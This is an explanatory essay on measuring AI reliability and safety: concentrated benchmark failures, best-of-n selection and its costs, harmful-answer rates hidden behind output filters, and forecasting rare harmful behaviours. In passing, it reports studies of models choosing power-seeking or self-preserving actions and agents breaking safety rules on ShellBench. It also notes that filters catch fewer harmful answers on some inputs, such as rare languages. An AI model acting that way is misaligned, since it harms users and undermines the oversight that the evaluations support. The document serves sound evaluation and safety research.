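Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a few families. If mistakes had been equally likely on every question, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. Instead, all of its wrong answers, 2.2% of the total, came from about 7.6% of families, so it got roughly 29% of the answers in those families wrong. A user whose work depends on those kinds of questions would see failures far more often than 2.2% of the time.

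Across all models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text, so developers can't expect longer answers to fix most of these errors.

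The scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary questions, because DeepMind kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. At least three of four human raters also had to answer each original question correctly, but the raters still made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt. A fair comparison between people and models on the all-correct measure would require people to answer all sixteen prompts too.

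### The kinds of failure and their cost

Failures with the same score can do very different amounts of harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists four kinds of failure in τ-bench: giving incorrect information, breaking the company's rules, leaving a transaction unfinished, and misunderstanding what the customer wants. A customer will probably notice an unfinished transaction and ask again, but may act on incorrect information.

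Selection can hide a failed attempt only if the system can undo it, so it can hide a program that fails its tests but not an email that has already been sent. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often the more serious failures occur on ShellBench, a test of agents on 100 everyday tasks such as reconciling expenses and answering email. Of 53,100 graded runs by twelve models, 15.7% failed at least one safety check.

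At that average rate, an agent that made five independent attempts at each task would fail a safety check at least once on up to 57% of tasks. If the attempts ran in an isolated copy of the user's files, the system could discard the failed ones. On live accounts, best-of-five would cause about five times as many safety failures as a single attempt.

The discarded attempts also cost money. Kwok and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt and 86.5% when a verifier chose among five. If each attempt costs $1, the cost per solved task is $1.20 with one attempt and $5.78 with five. Each additional solved task costs about $118, excluding the cost of the verifier, because four extra attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $400 and solve only 3.4 more tasks. This might be worthwhile when a software fault would be costly, but hardly for routine work.

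### Filtered and unfiltered failure rates

Developers often put a verifier between a model and its users to filter out harmful content. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, the verifier blocks 99% of harmful answers, and the system receives 10 million requests a day.

| Filter | Harmful answers the policy writes | Harmful answers users see |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 99% | 10,000 | 100 |
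| Blocks 99% on most requests but only 50% on one request in 20 | 10,000 | 345 |
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The filter protects users well, but the policy's own rate of harmful answers is the same in every row. That rate matters when the model runs without the filter, for example inside the company or after the developer publishes the weights. It also matters for inputs the filter handles badly, such as requests in a language that was rare in its training data. In the second row, those inputs are 5% of requests but account for 250 of the 345 harmful answers users see.

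Two policies can also look equally safe behind different filters. If another policy writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests and its filter blocks 90% of those answers, its users see one in 100,000 requests, the same rate as in the first row. Without filters, users of the first policy would see harmful answers ten times as often as users of the second. A developer who records the blocked answers can tell the two policies apart. The developer will also notice sooner if an update makes the first policy worse, because it writes a hundred times as many harmful answers as its users see.

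A model's failure rate also varies greatly between requests, and a single answer to each request doesn't reveal this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they compared the answer from greedy decoding with 10,000 ordinary samples, and used a trained judge to decide which answers were harmful.

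| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look identical in the first column but are ten points apart in the second. But the second column is a form of coverage, so the judge's false positives accumulate. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear in that column even for a perfectly safe model. The judge was probably better than that, since Olmo's figure is only 17.9%. If the judge's errors were spread evenly over requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. Errors at that rate could explain much of Olmo's figure but not Llama's.

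These models are small and gave no extended reasoning, so the percentages don't carry over to leading models. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A model that gives no harmful answers in 10,000 samples may still give some in use. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a test of that size would find none about 5% of the time. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 harmful answers daily.

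In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that seems safe after one answer may have a probability of one in 10,000. They used the highest probabilities in a test to estimate how high the probabilities would go in a larger set of queries.

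Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They argue from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, that the score for Q(n) should rise in a straight line with log n when n is large. This is equivalent to

−log Q(n) ≈ C·n^(−d),

where C and d are positive constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

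For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above one in 1,000,000, and the most dangerous 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. The method multiplies by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in n, giving probabilities of about one in 460 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and one in 60 for the most dangerous in 100,000.

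The method resembles Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasts of coverage, but those forecasts depend on the questions a policy almost never gets right, while this method uses the opposite end of the distribution, the few queries most likely to cause harm.

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the scores.

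Most of these tests used the model's probability of writing one specific harmful text, because calculating it takes only one pass through the model. In a smaller test, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions under different instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst case.

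A low maximum doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With a million queries at one in a million each, this is 63%, although no single query is dangerous.

The forecasts assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the test contains, but attackers have strong reasons to send different ones. The forecasts were also tested only on extrapolations of up to a factor of 1,000, much less than is needed to go from a typical test to billions of requests.

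Later studies address some of these problems. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed text, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs. Their estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% fairly accurately. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators couldn't use it on a commercial model.

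*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tries to make the test queries realistic. Developers take past conversations with identifying details removed, have the new model write the next reply, and check the replies for misbehaviour. They can then publish an expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards. Agents are the hardest to test this way, because a realistic test has to reconstruct the files and accounts that their tools would change. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that such simulations are less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

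Eshra and colleagues find rare events in stages. They start with prompts whose answers are, for example, among the worst 10%, then search near those prompts for the worst 10% of that group, and so on. Three stages reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. As few as 200 answers can be enough, even for leading commercial models. But they generate the prompts artificially, study behaviours such as extremely long answers, and warn that the results don't estimate how often such behaviours occur in real use.

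### How developers and evaluators report scores

Developers sometimes publish scores with and without selection. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and 82.0% when it made several attempts in parallel and one was selected. The failure rate fell by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.0%. With both scores, readers can separate the performance of the model's single attempts from that of the full system. To judge consistency and compute use, they would also need the share of tasks solved on every attempt and the number of attempts.

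Independent evaluators often run a task several times without selecting the best answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the rules for the nine tests in the company's intelligence index. Four tests use one run per task, three use three runs and two use five. Several of the repeated tests report pass@1, so the extra runs make the average more precise without counting only the best attempt. For all five repeated tests, the evaluator could also publish the share of tasks the model got right at least once and the share it got right every time, without running anything more. One test is marked "all-pass", which seems to mean that an answer must meet every grading criterion, not that every run must succeed.

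Some scoring rules prevent an average from hiding a serious failure. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the nine tests, an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule, even if it completes the rest of the task. But an agent that breaks safety rules can still get the same score as one that fails harmlessly, so the number of violations should appear separately.

The boundary between a model and a system is often unclear. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running that benchmark on 484 of its 500 tasks, with no internet access and a limit of 2 million newly processed tokens per run. It doesn't specify whether an agent may write several repairs within that limit and submit the best, which would put selection inside a single run. Developers also use different sets of tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. Such differences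 usually have small effects, but they matter when two models' scores are a point apart.

### Matching figures to questions

Someone who buys a complete system can reasonably reply that only the selected answers matter to them and that the discarded ones are the seller's concern. Selection can also make a system much more reliable. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, sampling three answers and using an oracle that always picks a correct one if there is one raises the success rate to 99.9%. The chance of eight correct results in a row then rises from 43% to 99%.

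An ordinary verifier will do less well, and if it consistently scores the same wrong answer highest, the system will consistently return that answer. The buyer should therefore measure the all-correct rate on the answers the system returns, though people with other purposes need different figures.

| Purpose | Figures to ask for |
|---|---|
| Buying a system | Selected accuracy and all-correct rate for the answers it returns, and the total cost per solved task |
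| Comparing models | Pass@1 and all-correct rate without selection, on the same tasks and with the same limits. If the scores include selection, the same verifier and number of attempts for each model, and the verifier's accuracy with the candidates withheld |
| Planning training | Pass@1, coverage by sound solutions, and the share of questions with both right and wrong answers |
| Assessing risk | Rate of harmful answers among all samples before filtering, the rate after filtering for each kind of input, and a forecast for the expected number of requests |
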